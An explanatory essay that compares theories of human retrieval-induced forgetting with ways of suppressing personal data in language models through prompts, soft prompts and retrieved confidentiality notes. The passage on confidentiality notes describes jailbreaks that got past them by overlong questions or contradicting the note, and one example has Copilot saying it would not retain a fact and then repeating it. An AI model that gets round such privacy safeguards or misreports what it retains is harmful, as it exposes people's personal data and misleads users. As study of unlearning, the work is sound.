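Here s is the strength of the link between the cue and a trace, and the 1 stands for everything the cue was linked to before the experiment. Suppose that Fruit is linked to Orange and Banana with a strength of 2 each, and that a person who samples Banana recovers the word 90% of the time. The chance of recalling Banana in one attempt is then 2/5 × 0.9, or 36%. If practice raises Orange's strength from 2 to 5, the chance falls to 2/8 × 0.9, or 22.5%. Banana's trace is intact, since its strength is still 2, and it is recalled less often only because Orange's link to the cue is stronger.

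This account explains the extra forgetting well when people can write down the practised words first. Restudy seems to be a problem for it, because restudy also strengthens Orange but hardly harms recall of Banana. *Retrieval-induced forgetting in recall* reports the same contrast. Because the account has two stages, however, restudy might make Orange easier to recover without making Fruit more likely to lead to Orange. Recall of Orange would then improve, but Banana's share of the sampling would stay at 2/5.

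That reply does not work for the impossible searches that Storm, Bjork and colleagues used in *Is retrieval success a necessary condition for retrieval-induced forgetting?*, because those searches strengthened nothing. Hellerstedt and Johansson (2016), in *Competitive Semantic Memory Retrieval*, repeated the test with only 18 people and also concluded that the forgetting does not depend on finding a word.

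Cue independence is the other difficulty. If Monkey is linked to Banana with a strength of 2 and not to Orange at all, the chance of sampling Banana from Monkey is 2/3 both before and after practice. Tomlinson and colleagues showed that interference during recovery could still cause forgetting with a new cue. They used the think/no-think task with 84 students, who learned pairs such as plane–doctor. When the students saw "plane" again, they had to avoid thinking of "doctor" for four seconds. With other pairs, they only had to press the enter key as fast as possible. Later they had to recall the words from the original cue and from a new one, such as "nurse", and to choose the studied word from two alternatives. The table gives the results for weakly learned pairs.

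| Test | Baseline | After not thinking | After pressing enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original cue | 73% | 60% | 62% |
| New cue | 54% | 44% | 49% |
| Recognition | 94% | 92% | 93% |

Across all the pairs, pressing a key caused as much forgetting as deliberate suppression. Tomlinson and colleagues suggest that "plane" sometimes calls up a partial memory of "doctor", and that the student learns to follow this partial memory with something else, such as a key press. Every cue relies on the same recovery stage, so this new response also competes with "doctor" when the cue is "nurse". In their fitted model, the weak words have a strength of 5.9 and the new response a strength of 1. The chance of recovery therefore drops from 5.9/6.9 to 5.9/7.9, and recall with the cue "nurse" drops from 47% to 41%, even though "doctor" keeps its full strength.

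The model's predictions were close to all 24 average scores in the experiment, although a statistical test rejected it as an exact description. The model concerns deliberate avoidance, not retrieval practice, but a similar process could operate when someone searching for a fruit in "Wo" half-remembers Banana and rejects it. Failure to recall an item from a new cue is therefore weaker evidence that its trace is damaged or suppressed than it first seems.

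Another argument against interference is now weaker. In some experiments, the people whose practised words gained most did not forget the most competitors. Raaijmakers (2016), in *On testing the strength independence assumption in retrieval-induced forgetting*, simulated many of these experiments with a simplified SAM model, in which strengthening the practised words causes the forgetting. The simulated participants usually showed no significant correlation between strengthening and forgetting either, so its absence in real participants does not count against interference. Interference still does not easily explain why people forget common category members but not uncommon ones, or why the rats forgot B but recognised the object they met after practice.

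### The context account

Rupprecht and Bäuml (2017) note that some findings challenge inhibition and some challenge blocking. Jonker and colleagues offered an explanation that requires neither. People store memories together with a mental context, which includes their surroundings, their mood and what they are trying to do. This context shifts when students stop studying words and start searching their memory. At the test, the cue Drink takes them back to the study phase, the only phase in which they saw drinks. The cue Fruit tends to take them back to the more recent practice phase, where Banana did not appear. In this account, the trace of Banana is unchanged, and students fail to recall it because they are searching the wrong context.

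Jonker and colleagues tested this with restudy, which normally causes no forgetting. In one experiment, 30 students studied 48 words and restudied some of them, and this caused no forgetting of competitors. Other students spent a minute between the two phases imagining their parents' house and sketching its layout, to change their mental context, and they did forget competitors. In a repeat of the experiment, students who did this task recalled 54% of competitors and 63% of baseline items. When a further group also answered questions before the test about arriving at the laboratory and studying the words, which should have brought the study context back, the difference disappeared (56% against 57% in the repeat). The inhibition account predicts neither the forgetting nor its disappearance, because none of these students had practised retrieval.

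A final experiment tested 164 people using ordinary retrieval practice. During study, each category appeared with a short video, perhaps of a fire engine. During practice, the practised categories appeared with a different video, perhaps of a kitchen. Participants who saw the practice videos again at the test showed clear forgetting. Those who saw the study videos again showed no significant forgetting, and the difference between the groups was significant.

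The experiment shows that a mismatch of contexts can produce this pattern, but in the group with clear forgetting, the mismatch was part of the design. Baseline words came with the video from their study phase, and competitors came with a video from another phase. The experiment did not test whether people in an ordinary experiment, without videos, switch between contexts from one category to the next. It is harder for an inhibition theorist to explain why the forgetting disappeared with the study videos.

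The restudy result is also in dispute. Buchli, Storm and Bjork (2015) tested it directly and found that changing mental context before restudy was not enough to cause forgetting. The context account also does not easily explain forgetting with new cues, which have no link to the practice phase. Jonker and colleagues concede that such forgetting is the strongest argument for inhibition, though they stress that many attempts to find it have failed.

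More than one process may be involved. In *The critical importance of timing of retrieval practice* (2023), 224 students practised retrieval at different times after studying. Practice soon after study caused forgetting of the unpractised words. With longer delays, this effect disappeared and then reversed, all within about 20 minutes. Practice after several days or a week still improved recall of those words. The study's explanation is that early practice causes inhibition and blocking, while later practice brings back the study context, which people have left by then.

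### Weakened connections in a neural network

According to the interference and context accounts, the trace stays intact. In *A Neural Network Model of Retrieval-Induced Forgetting*, Norman, Newman and Detre (2007) used a simulated network of units that stand for nerve cells to show how practice might change it. Each word is represented by a set of units, each standing for one feature of the word, and connections let these units activate one another. The network stores the word only in the strengths of these connections, which are numbers, like the weights of a language model.

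During practice, the network first settles on the units for Orange. General inhibition, which reduces the activity of all units, keeps the others inactive. The simulation then raises and lowers this inhibition in a regular rhythm. When inhibition rises, the weakly connected parts of Orange become inactive, and the network strengthens their connections. When it falls, units that were close to becoming active do so. These include Banana's features, because the cue Fruit partly excites them, and the network weakens their connections. Guava's features receive too little input to become active, so their connections stay the same.

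A single rule does both jobs. If X and Y are the activities of two connected units at successive moments t and t + 1, the connection changes by

Δw = r × [X(t + 1) × Y(t + 1) − X(t) × Y(t)]

The learning rate r is negative while the brake moves away from its normal level and positive while it returns. For example, suppose r has a magnitude of 0.1 and two of Banana's units both rise from 0 to 0.5 as the brake loosens. Their product rises by 0.25, so the connection between them changes by −0.1 × 0.25 = −0.025. As the brake returns to normal, both units fall back to 0 and the connection changes by 0.1 × −0.25 = −0.025, which leaves it 0.05 weaker after one cycle.

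The weakening depends on the competing memory being moderately active. If Banana is so strong that its units are active before the brake loosens, the network weakens their connections less. *A neural network model of differentiation and integration of competing memories* (2024) describes a later model of the same type, in which strongly active competitors become more closely connected to the practised memory. This could explain why practising one fact sometimes helps people remember closely related ones.

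The simulations reproduced many of the experimental results. When the cue was the complete pair Fruit–Orange, as in restudy, Orange outcompeted Banana so easily that Banana's units stayed inactive and kept their connections. After retrieval practice, new cues for Banana also worked less well, because its features supported one another less. In tests that gave part of the word as well as its category, the forgetting remained when Norman and colleagues allowed learning only while the brake was loose, but disappeared when they allowed it only while the brake was tight. In the second case, Orange grew stronger but Banana did not grow weaker. When the test gave only the category name, blocking also contributed to the forgetting.

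Weakening can also leave a memory recallable from some cues. Norman and colleagues discuss an experiment by Perfect and colleagues (2004), in which people learned an arbitrary pair such as Zinc–Apple before the main experiment. Practising other fruits did not impair recall of Apple from Zinc. In their simulation, Norman and colleagues have people concentrate on the study phase during practice, so the older Zinc–Apple memory stays inactive and keeps its connections.

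The simulation's fit to the data does not establish that brains work this way. Norman and colleagues had good evidence that activity can weaken connections between nerve cells, but they called the link between their model's rhythm and real brain waves only suggestive. The model does show that the behavioural results are compatible with a change in storage. It contradicts the Bjorks' assumption that storage strength never falls, so the claim that nothing is erased remains a hypothesis. A connection that drops from 0.8 to 0.6 has lost part of what it stored, even if enough remains for the person to recall the word under better conditions.

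### Forgetting that fades and forgetting that lasts

If people recall a competitor later without studying it again, some record of it must have survived. MacLeod and Macrae (2001), whose study Norman and colleagues describe, gave the final test either 5 minutes or 24 hours after practice. After 5 minutes, practice had clearly improved recall of the practised items and impaired recall of their competitors. After 24 hours, most of the benefit remained but the forgetting was gone. Saunders and MacLeod (2002) reported a similar result.

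This could be recovery, but the difference between baseline items and competitors can also vanish without it. Suppose people recall 50% of baseline items and 40% of competitors after five minutes. If they recall 50% of both a day later, the competitors have recovered. If they recall 35% of both, ordinary forgetting has lowered recall of the baseline items, and no competitors need have recovered. Bjork therefore looks for a rise in absolute recall over time. He reports that such rises are common when people or animals learn two competing things in turn, and that the earlier one can at least partly recover after seconds, months or years.

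Other experiments found that the forgetting lasts. Storm, Bjork and Bjork still found it after a week, and Bekinschtein and colleagues found it undiminished after 24 hours, though in only eight rats. *Resurrected memories* (2021) compared people tested soon after practice with people tested 24 hours later, after a night's sleep, and found that the outcome depended on the material. Among items learned far apart in time from the practised ones, practice impaired memory for those related in meaning when people were tested soon afterwards, but improved it a day later. It impaired memory for unrelated items at both times. Because the group that slept also waited longer, the comparison cannot separate the effect of sleep from that of time.

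These results do not decide between the accounts. If a shift of context causes the forgetting, it could fade as people's state of mind changes overnight. The fading is a problem for the simplest form of the network model, which strengthens Orange and weakens Banana by the same rule, so both effects should last equally long. Norman and colleagues suggest that sleep may repair the damage. In related simulations, random activity reactivated a weakened memory, and the learning rule then strengthened its weak parts. If sleep does this, a memory could recover completely even though practice had changed what was stored, so recovery shows only that enough of the memory remained to rebuild it.

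### Recognition and relearning

A recognition test shows people the word instead of asking them to produce it, so it can reveal memories that they cannot recall. In the experiment by Tomlinson and colleagues, students recognised the words they had avoided about as well as the others, which suggests that those memories had survived. Bjork describes a similar pattern when people are told to forget a list. They recall less of it but recognise and relearn it normally.

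Results from recognition tests after retrieval practice are more mixed. Starns and Hicks (2004) found forgetting, as Chu and colleagues did later, but Jonker and colleagues report that several of their attempts failed to find it. Verde and Perfect (2011) found forgetting when people could take their time but not when they had to answer quickly. Quick answers rely mostly on familiarity, while slower ones also rely on recollecting the occasion. Practice may therefore make it harder to recollect having studied Banana without making the word less familiar.

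The most sensitive traditional test is relearning. The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus introduced it in 1885, using himself as the only subject. He learned lists of nonsense syllables until he could recite them, waited, and measured how much less work he needed to learn them again:

savings = (work to learn − work to relearn) / work to learn

If a list took ten minutes to learn and six to relearn, the savings are 40%. Ebbinghaus saved about 58% after 20 minutes, 34% after a day and 21% after a month, often with lists he could no longer recite. Bjork expects the same of everyday memories, such as an old telephone number that a person can no longer recall. He thinks the number is still in memory and quick to relearn, but his essay gives no measurements of this.

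Storm, Bjork and Bjork used relearning to study retrieval-induced forgetting in 2008 and found that competitors gained more from further study than baseline items did. This fits the new theory of disuse, in which an item with high storage strength and low retrieval strength gains a lot from further study. But competitors could also have gained more because they started lower and had more room to improve. Because participants had already studied both kinds of word, the comparison also cannot measure how much of the original trace was left.

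An experiment that measures savings in relearning would need equally difficult words that the participants had never studied. Suppose that new words take five presentations to learn, baseline words three and competitors four. The savings relative to new words would be 40% for baseline words and 20% for competitors. That would prove that some memory of the competitors remained and suggest that practice had weakened it. If competitors took five presentations, like new words, the trace might be gone, or it might be too weak to save a whole presentation. A researcher cannot settle the matter by comparing a participant with an otherwise identical one who never saw the word.

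## What a suppressing prompt changes in a model and what it leaves alone

A suppressing prompt changes only the model's input and the temporary results the model computes from it. It does not change the weights, whereas psychologists dispute whether practice alters a memory trace in people.

### The same weights with a different input

Let s be the suppressing prompt, q the user's question and θ the weights. Before Anna Berg's complaint, the model's answers y followed the distribution p(y | q; θ). The prompt changes this distribution to p(y | s, q; θ) but leaves θ unchanged.

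The prompt takes effect while the model computes its answer. The model turns each token of s and q into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, the vector for one token picks up information from the tokens before it. Because s comes before q, it changes the vectors for "Anna Berg" and "phone number", and therefore the final probabilities. These intermediate vectors are the model's activations, and the software can discard them when the conversation ends.

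Every input without s therefore gets exactly the same output distribution as before, since that distribution depends only on the input and θ. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) make this argument formally in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They divide a language model into a step that modifies the input, the network with its weights, and a rule for choosing tokens. Suppression by prompt replaces only the first, so an auditor who removes the prompt recovers the original system. Hu and colleagues describe the information as "never removed—only masked", and they left prompt-based methods out of their experiments because the outcome was certain.

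They also conclude that these methods fail to satisfy the GDPR's right to erasure. This conclusion goes further than the technical argument because it assumes that the weights contain personal data, which the Hamburg and Danish authorities dispute. The technical argument applies only to people who can run the model without s. Users of a hosted chatbot normally cannot, so how well s protects Berg against them depends on what the model does while s is in place.

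### A worked example

The last layer gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The software converts the logits z into probabilities with the formula

p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose, for simplicity, that the model has only three possible answers to the question about Berg's number, each a single token. The prompt raises the logit of the refusal from 3 to 8 and changes nothing else.

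| Answer | Logit without s | Probability without s | Logit with s | Probability with s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 5 | 84.4% | 5 | 4.7% |
| Wrong number | 2 | 4.2% | 2 | 0.2% |
| Refusal | 3 | 11.4% | 8 | 95.0% |

The true number becomes much less likely even though its logit has not changed, much as Banana becomes harder to recall in the interference account when Orange's link to the cue grows stronger. The true number is still about 20 times more likely than the wrong one, because exp(5 − 2) ≈ 20. Someone who asked many times and ignored the refusals would see the true number in about 95% of the remaining answers, with or without the prompt. But if the software always chose the most likely token, the model would refuse every time and the suppression would look perfect.

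Real prompts may also change the ratio between the probabilities of the true number and the wrong one. If s also lowered the true number's logit from 5 to 1, its probability would fall to 0.09%, and the wrong number would be almost three times as likely as the true one. Someone who asked repeatedly would then tend to get the wrong number more often. Without s, the true number would still have a probability of 84%.

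False statements in the context can cause shifts this large. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, asked three small models questions they could answer correctly on their own. The researchers added an authoritative-sounding sentence with a false answer, such as a wrong place of birth, and told the models to copy the answer from the context if it contained one. The models then almost never gave the true answer.

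Farahani and colleagues next added a vector to the activations at the tokens of the false answer. They had calculated the vector to steer a model away from its context, and they used it for all kinds of questions, so it could not have supplied the individual answers. At the best layer, the true answer returned for 25% to 74% of the questions, depending on the model and the set of questions. The weights therefore still encoded many of the answers that had disappeared from the output. However, the intervention was crude and sometimes made the text less fluent.

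### Plain instructions

The simplest suppressing prompt is an ordinary sentence like the one in Berg's case. In an early study, *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) found that such instructions and output filters could achieve results comparable to fine-tuning (training the weights further). They took this as a sign that researchers needed better measures to tell the two kinds of method apart, and did not present prompts as a general solution.

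Plain instructions have worked less well in other experiments. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CAP*, tested them on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. It correctly answered 88.8% of a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology with no prompt, and 85.0% when instructed to withhold this knowledge. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, dropped further, from 83.6% to 68.4%. The instruction also lowered GPT-4.1's score on an unrelated test of general knowledge from 84.7% to 80.1%. Both models are well behind current ones, which may follow such instructions better. Multiple-choice questions are also a harsh test, because a single letter can reveal the withheld knowledge.

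An operator can add examples of the desired behaviour to the instruction, but these can make a model refuse questions it should answer. *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues, 2024) describes a test in which a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 had to reply "forgot" to questions about a specified item and answer all others. With five examples in the prompt, it replied "forgot" to 90% of the questions about that item but correctly answered only 25% of the others.

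### False answers in the context

Instead of telling the model to keep quiet, an operator can show it wrong answers. Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju (2023), in *In-Context Unlearning*, introduced this method for tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative. To suppress what a model learned from one review, they built a prompt in three steps:

1. They put the review at the start with a label other than the true one.
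2. They added two to six other reviews from the training data with their correct labels.
3. They added the review or question that the model had to deal with.

The false label makes the model less confident about the review. With only two correctly labelled reviews alongside it, the model's confidence fell unnaturally low, which made the forgotten example easier to detect than with no unlearning at all. Four or six worked best. The method worked much less well when Pawelczyk and colleagues replaced the review in the first step with a random one, or left its label unchanged.

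The study compared unlearned models with models that had never seen the forgotten examples, which is close to the standard of a reference model, though only for outputs. It trained ten models on different samples of the data, so that only some had seen a given example. It then used a statistical test to judge from a model's confidence whether the model had unlearned the example or had never seen it. The test allowed a false alarm rate of 1%, so guessing would also detect 1% of the unlearned examples. In 14 of 16 comparisons, the test detected fewer unlearned examples when the prompt gave them false labels than after gradient ascent, even though gradient ascent changes the weights.

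The method worked less well when the task was answering questions about a text, which is closer to Berg's case. Even before unlearning, the test detected only 2.47% of the examples, so there was little detection to reduce. With ten false answers in the context, it detected 1.40%, but the model's accuracy on other questions fell from 72.2% to 60.3%.

Later results depend heavily on the test. In the experiments by Wang, Guo and colleagues, false answers reduced GPT-4.1's score on the biology questions to 38.6%, far lower than the plain instruction did. But in *When Machine Unlearning Meets Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) counted only 5.4% of GPT-4o's answers as forgotten. They asked open questions about topics such as Harry Potter, and the false answers in the context belonged to different questions about the same topics. A false answer to one question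 evidently did little to suppress the answers to others.

To apply the method to Berg, the operator would put a false phone number next to her name in the prompt, perhaps followed by the real numbers of a few other club members. Pawelczyk and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes extract a prompt, and this one would contain personal data. The prompt also grows with each complaint, so the method suits a handful of complaints better than thousands.

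### Learned prompts

A developer can also let a training program find the prompt. A soft prompt is a series of vectors that replace the vectors for ordinary words and need not correspond to any words. The program freezes the model's weights and adjusts only these vectors. *Controlling the Extraction of Memorized Data from Large Language Models via Prompt-Tuning* (2023) describes two kinds of soft prompt for the same frozen model, one that made it reproduce more memorised text and one that made it reproduce less. The amount of memorised text that a model reproduces in a test therefore depends partly on the prompt.

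Bhaila, Van and Wu (2024), in *Soft Prompting for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, used soft prompts to suppress chosen training examples. Their program minimised the sum

L = L_f + α × L_r + β × L_kl

L_f is small when the model gives a neutral answer such as "unknown" to examples from the forget set. L_r is small when it answers the other examples correctly, and L_kl is small when its probabilities for those examples stay close to the original ones. α and β set how much the other examples count. For a model with 6.7 billion weights, the program adjusted about 1.2 million numbers in the prompt.

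One forget set consisted of film reviews that mentioned particular people. With the soft prompt, accuracy on these reviews fell from 99.7% to 13.0%, while accuracy on the rest hardly changed (99.9% to 99.2%). The prompt was less precise on longer reviews of businesses, where accuracy fell only to 55.0% on the forget set and dropped from 99.3% to 89.7% on the rest.

A reference model that had never seen the forgotten film reviews would probably have judged most of them correctly, rather than only 13%. Before suppression, the model correctly judged 96.1% of new reviews that mentioned the same people. With the soft prompt, that figure fell to 16.1%, so the prompt had suppressed a whole topic, including reviews that the model could not have memorised. Bhaila and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that an attacker who sees only the outputs would struggle to tell whether a forgotten review had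 been in the training data. But an answer of "unknown" to an easy question could itself reveal that the review had been there.

Bhaila and colleagues also plotted activations from the last layer. Without the soft prompt, positive and negative reviews formed separate groups. With it, the reviews to be forgotten moved away from the others, and the positive and negative ones among them mixed together. So the prompt changes the model's internal computation as well as its output, even though the weights are frozen.

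Training a soft prompt requires access to the weights. CAP, the method of Wang, Guo and colleagues, avoids this by writing prompts in ordinary tokens. A small model with 0.6 billion weights reads each question and produces several short prompts for the large model. During training, it receives a reward when the large model gives a wrong answer to a question from the forget set or a right answer to any other question. In use, a further instruction picks the most suitable prompt. The researchers trained the small model together with a version of Llama 2 and then used it with other models, including GPT-4.1. The table gives the percentage of questions GPT-4.1 answered correctly.

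| Questions | No prompt | Plain instruction | False answers | CAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 88.8 | 85.0 | 38.6 | 35.9 |
| Hazardous chemistry | 74.0 | 71.6 | 49.2 | 37.8 |
| Cybersecurity | 66.5 | 66.1 | 24.6 | 29.1 |
| General knowledge | 84.7 | 80.1 | 81.5 | 80.6 |

CAP suppressed the most in biology and chemistry, and it reduced general knowledge only slightly more than the false answers did. On questions about famous people, the score for similarity to the correct answer fell from 87.6 to 7.5 with CAP and to 69.8 with the plain instruction.

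Wang, Guo and colleagues also found that CAP weakened the activations for sensitive words, and they call the result "deep unlearning". The name is misleading because removing the prompt generator restores the knowledge completely, which they present as an advantage of the method.

### Retrieved confidentiality notes

A prompt that lists every protected person would soon become too long. Wang, Zhu and colleagues solve this with retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant ones to the context. Their documents are confidentiality notes. Each note has a description of the protected topic, so that the search can find the note, and an instruction to the model to keep the topic secret. If a question matches no note, the model receives the question without one.

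Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested the method with five questions on each of 100 Wikipedia topics. GPT-4o, which also did the searching, judged that no answer from GPT-4o, Gemini or a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 revealed the secret. When the researchers rephrased the questions, the share of Llama 2's answers that didn't reveal it fell to 97.4%. They also tried several well-known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its instructions, and GPT-4o still answered without revealing the secret in more than 87% of cases. Some attacks succeeded because a very long question kept the search from finding the note, and others because the jailbreak contradicted the note.

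Adding notes for five topics took about a minute, compared with 79 minutes for gradient ascent. Wang, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the model retains the knowledge. When they protect a particular training example, they also copy the example into the note to make it easy to find. Their example note gives an invented woman's home and email addresses, followed by an instruction to keep them secret. A note like this for Berg would contain her phone number, so the operator would be storing a second copy and giving it to the model whenever someone asked about her. If the instruction failed, the model could repeat the number from the note, even if it had never memorised it.

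### Models that "pretend to forget"

The methods so far use models that were not trained to obey this kind of prompt, but Takashiro and colleagues trained models to do so. They put a word, such as "Paris", between two special markers at the start of the input. The model had to reply "forgot" if the marked word was the correct answer to the question, and answer normally otherwise. This training changed the weights once, and afterwards a user could mark any word by changing only the input.

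In the main comparison, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 correctly said "forgot" in 85% of cases and correctly answered 80% of the other questions about authors. On questions about world facts, which the training had not covered, it correctly said "forgot" in 92.3% of cases and correctly answered 42.7% of the other questions. All the scores for authors are multiples of five, so the test may have included as few as 20 questions of each kind.

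Takashiro and colleagues examined the models with the logit lens, a method that converts the activations from an intermediate layer into token probabilities as if that layer were the last. They marked "Paris" to be forgotten and asked where to find the Eiffel Tower. Near the end of the input, "Paris" was the most likely token from the middle layers through to the final one. "Forgot" became the most likely only in the final layer, at the very last token of the input. Average probabilities over the world facts showed a similar pattern. They conclude that the models work out the answer, decide to withhold it at the last moment and so "pretend to forget". The phrase describes a sequence of computations and does not require any intention to deceive.

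Their summary figures support this less strongly than the example does. For each question, they counted the layers in which the correct answer was the most likely token. The averages ranged from 0.00 to 0.42 layers out of 32. Llama 2 averaged 0.14 on world facts with the main training method, which means the correct answer was the most likely token in any layer for at most one question in seven. "Paris" and "forgot" also appeared at different tokens of the input, so the lens did not show the model replacing one with the other at a single point.

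However, a low count does not show that the answer was gone. In one version of the experiment, Takashiro and colleagues trained only the last layer, and the count was almost always zero. They interpret this as more aggressive forgetting, but all the earlier layers kept their original weights. The lens only detects information that is already in the form of the output token.

The models' behaviour is the better evidence for suppression. When "Japan" was marked instead of "Paris", the same question about the Eiffel Tower led the model to answer "Paris", with its weights unchanged. Marking a different word could not have restored the answer if the model had lost it.

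### What can outlast a session

Information from a conversation can persist after the conversation ends, either outside the model's weights or through later training. Many chatbots now store earlier messages, or summaries of them, and add them to the context of later conversations. Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, shows that such information can be hard to delete. In one example, a user told ChatGPT a fact and asked it to forget it, but the fact appeared in the next exchange. In another, a user removed a fact from the saved memories of Microsoft's Copilot. Copilot said it would not retain the fact, but mentioned it again because the original message was still in the chat history.

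Deleting the original message does not always remove the information. In one example, a user mentions living in Paris and later asks for advice. After the first message is deleted, the later replies still reveal the city. Ohrimenko therefore counts a reply as affected by a message if the context the model used to write it contained either that message or another affected reply. Her system, DeLLM, records these links and deletes the whole chain. To keep the chains short, it gives the model only the most relevant earlier messages instead of all the recent ones. This problem does not involve the model's weights, because the information survives as stored text.

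However, if an operator uses chat logs to train the next version of its model, text from a conversation can affect the new weights. For example, if a user had pasted the club page into a chat, the next version could memorise Berg's number from the log, even if the developer had removed the page itself from the training text. If the logs also contained many refusals to give out her number, the new version could learn to refuse without a suppressing prompt.

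A developer can also do this deliberately, by training a model to imitate the way it behaves with the prompt. Researchers call this context distillation. The training looks for new weights θ′ such that, for a wide range of questions,

p(y | q; θ′) ≈ p(y | s, q; θ)

The suppression then no longer depends on s, so nobody can undo it by deleting that sentence. But the training copies the prompted model's outputs, including its leaks. In the worked example, a model that imitated those outputs perfectly would still give Berg's true number 4.7% of the time, 20 times as often as the wrong one, so its weights would still contain information about her number.

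### What suppression by prompt is good for

An operator can add a suppressing instruction or note to the prompt within minutes of a complaint, which matters to someone whose phone number is already circulating. Retraining a large model is slow and expensive, so Pawelczyk and colleagues recommend their method as a patch until the developer can update or retrain the model. A company that uses another firm's model may have no alternative, because it cannot change the weights.

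Suppression by prompt is also easy to reverse. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes prompt-level methods as trading strong guarantees of forgetting for efficiency and reversibility. Sometimes reversibility is the aim. Takashiro and colleagues describe a company whose model should discuss confidential projects with employees but not with outside consultants. Erasing the information would make the model useless to the employees.

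In Berg's case, a good prompt could stop casual users from getting her number, and most people who ask a chatbot for a phone number are casual users. The operator would have to include the prompt in every product that uses the model and retest it whenever the model changes. Even then, the prompt would not protect her from anyone with a copy of the weights.

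## Whether language models show retrieval-induced forgetting

Students in a retrieval-practice experiment forget Banana because they recalled Orange, without being told to forget it. Similarly, a language model shows retrieval-induced forgetting only if producing some information makes it worse at producing related information, without any instruction to withhold it. A suppressing prompt gives such an instruction, so its effect does not count. One study has tested for retrieval-induced forgetting directly, using information in a model's context. No published study appears to have run the retrieval-practice design on facts stored in the weights, such as Anna Berg's number.

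### Elaborating on one item in the context

In *Retrieval-Induced Forgetting in LLMs* (ICML 2026), Li and Wang gave models a context containing several related items, had them elaborate on one, and then asked them to recall the others. Elaboration lowered recall of the others by 11.2 percentage points in the 7-billion-weight version of Qwen-2.5 and by 24.9 points in the 72-billion-weight version.

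A further turn that listed every item by name reversed the loss almost completely, but only if it came after the elaboration. Li and Wang measure this as recovery, the share of lost recall that returns. If the larger model would have recalled 90% of the other items without elaboration, elaboration would reduce this to 65.1%. Listing the items after the elaboration gave 98% recovery, which would raise recall to 89.5%. Listing them before it gave −5% recovery, which would lower recall to 63.9%. In the smaller model, the late list gave full recovery and the early one about half.

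To find out how the late list works, Li and Wang measured attention, the mechanism by which a model draws information from earlier tokens when it computes the vectors for a new one. Attention to the original items in the late layers fell to 0.42 times its baseline level, whereas it should have risen if the list had revived them. Li and Wang conclude that the list puts a fresh copy of the items close to the question, and that the model uses the copy instead of the originals. In the human experiment, this would be like showing students the word Banana again just before the test.

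They also blocked attention to the elaboration. If the elaboration drew attention away from the other items, hiding it should have restored recall, but recovery was −21%. This result is hard to interpret because a mask that hides the elaboration from every later token leaves only a longer gap between the items and the question. Any remaining loss would have to come from that gap or from the disturbance the mask causes.

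The loss looks like the human effect, since dealing with one item impairs recall of its neighbours and a better cue brings them back, but the resemblance is limited in two ways. First, a model computes the vectors for each token only from that token and earlier ones, so an elaboration cannot alter the vectors of items that came before it. The original record therefore stays intact, whereas researchers dispute whether it does in people. Second, the forgetting cannot depend on retrieval in the way Anderson proposed for people. If a model's weights are fixed, its later answers have the same probabilities whether it wrote the elaboration itself or someone pasted the same tokens into the same place in the context, so practising retrieval has the same effect as rereading the result.

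A late reminder also helps when nothing has been elaborated. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) reports that models followed formatting instructions less reliably when the prompt also contained other tasks. A one-sentence reminder at the end to follow all the instructions above raised compliance from 67–87% to 90–100%. Repeating something near the end of a context seems to help in general, so recovery after a late list is weak evidence for a specific kind of forgetting.

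### Values that replace one another

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, studied a different human memory effect, proactive interference, in which older memories disrupt recall of newer ones. They gave models a stream of updates to 46 categories, such as "visual art: Pollock" and later "visual art: Basquiat", and asked for the latest value of each. The number of values per category ranged from 3 to 400. Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of that number, so each tenfold increase lowered accuracy by about the same amount until it reached zero. The wrong answers were mostly earlier values of the same category.

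The length of the text does not explain the decline. In one version, the stream stayed the same length while the number of categories the model had to report on varied. Llama 4 Maverick was almost perfect with two categories and scored below 5% with all 46.

Wang and Sun then inserted instructions to forget all previous updates to a category. At 100 updates, this improved accuracy by less than 10 percentage points and made GPT-4.1-mini worse. Wrong answers then clustered around the values just before the instruction, so the instruction seems to have drawn attention to the material the model was meant to ignore. Wang and Sun got much better results by inserting a fake exchange, made up of a question about the current values, an invented answer and a new request introducing the remaining updates. With this exchange, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it normally did at 30 to 45.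 The exchange marks the earlier values as part of a finished task, which resembles the shift of mental context in the context account of human forgetting.

These experiments involve competition between answers to the same cue but no practice, and they have no equivalent of a competitor that people studied equally well and then failed to recall. They resemble the interference account more than retrieval-induced forgetting. Wang and Sun's instruction, which failed, was also harder to follow than the instruction to refuse in Berg's case. It required the model to choose correctly among many similar values, whereas an instruction to refuse only has to make a refusal more likely. *Do LLMs Forget What They Should?* reports a similar difficulty in a set of 2,000 longer dialogues, where models did well until they had to disregard interfering information.

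In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) asked models for both the first and the latest value after the same kind of stream. Asking for the first value tests retroactive interference, in which newer material disrupts recall of older material. Across the 39 models that completed the whole test, average accuracy for the first value was 96.0% with 50 values per category, 72.9% with 100, 45.5% with 200 and 24.6% with 300. Accuracy for the latest value fell from 94% with three values to 3% with 300. On a score that combined results for every number of values tested, every model retained the first value better than the latest. People usually show the reverse in experiments with word pairs.

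The size of this difference depends on the model. OpenAI's o1 retrieved every first value even with 300 per category, but came 35th of 39 on the latest values. Claude Opus 4.5 did almost equally well on both. Larger models were better at retrieving the first value, but size hardly predicted how well they retrieved the latest one. When models got the latest value wrong, although it was still in the context, 56.1% of their errors were other values from the same category and 0.2% were invented values.

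Of the two tests, the first-value test is closer to retrieval-induced forgetting, because later material impairs access to earlier material. It resembles Hulbert and Anderson's experiment with the word pairs Moss–North and Moss–Damp, but it lacks the retrieval practice that caused the forgetting in that experiment.

### Statements the model has denied

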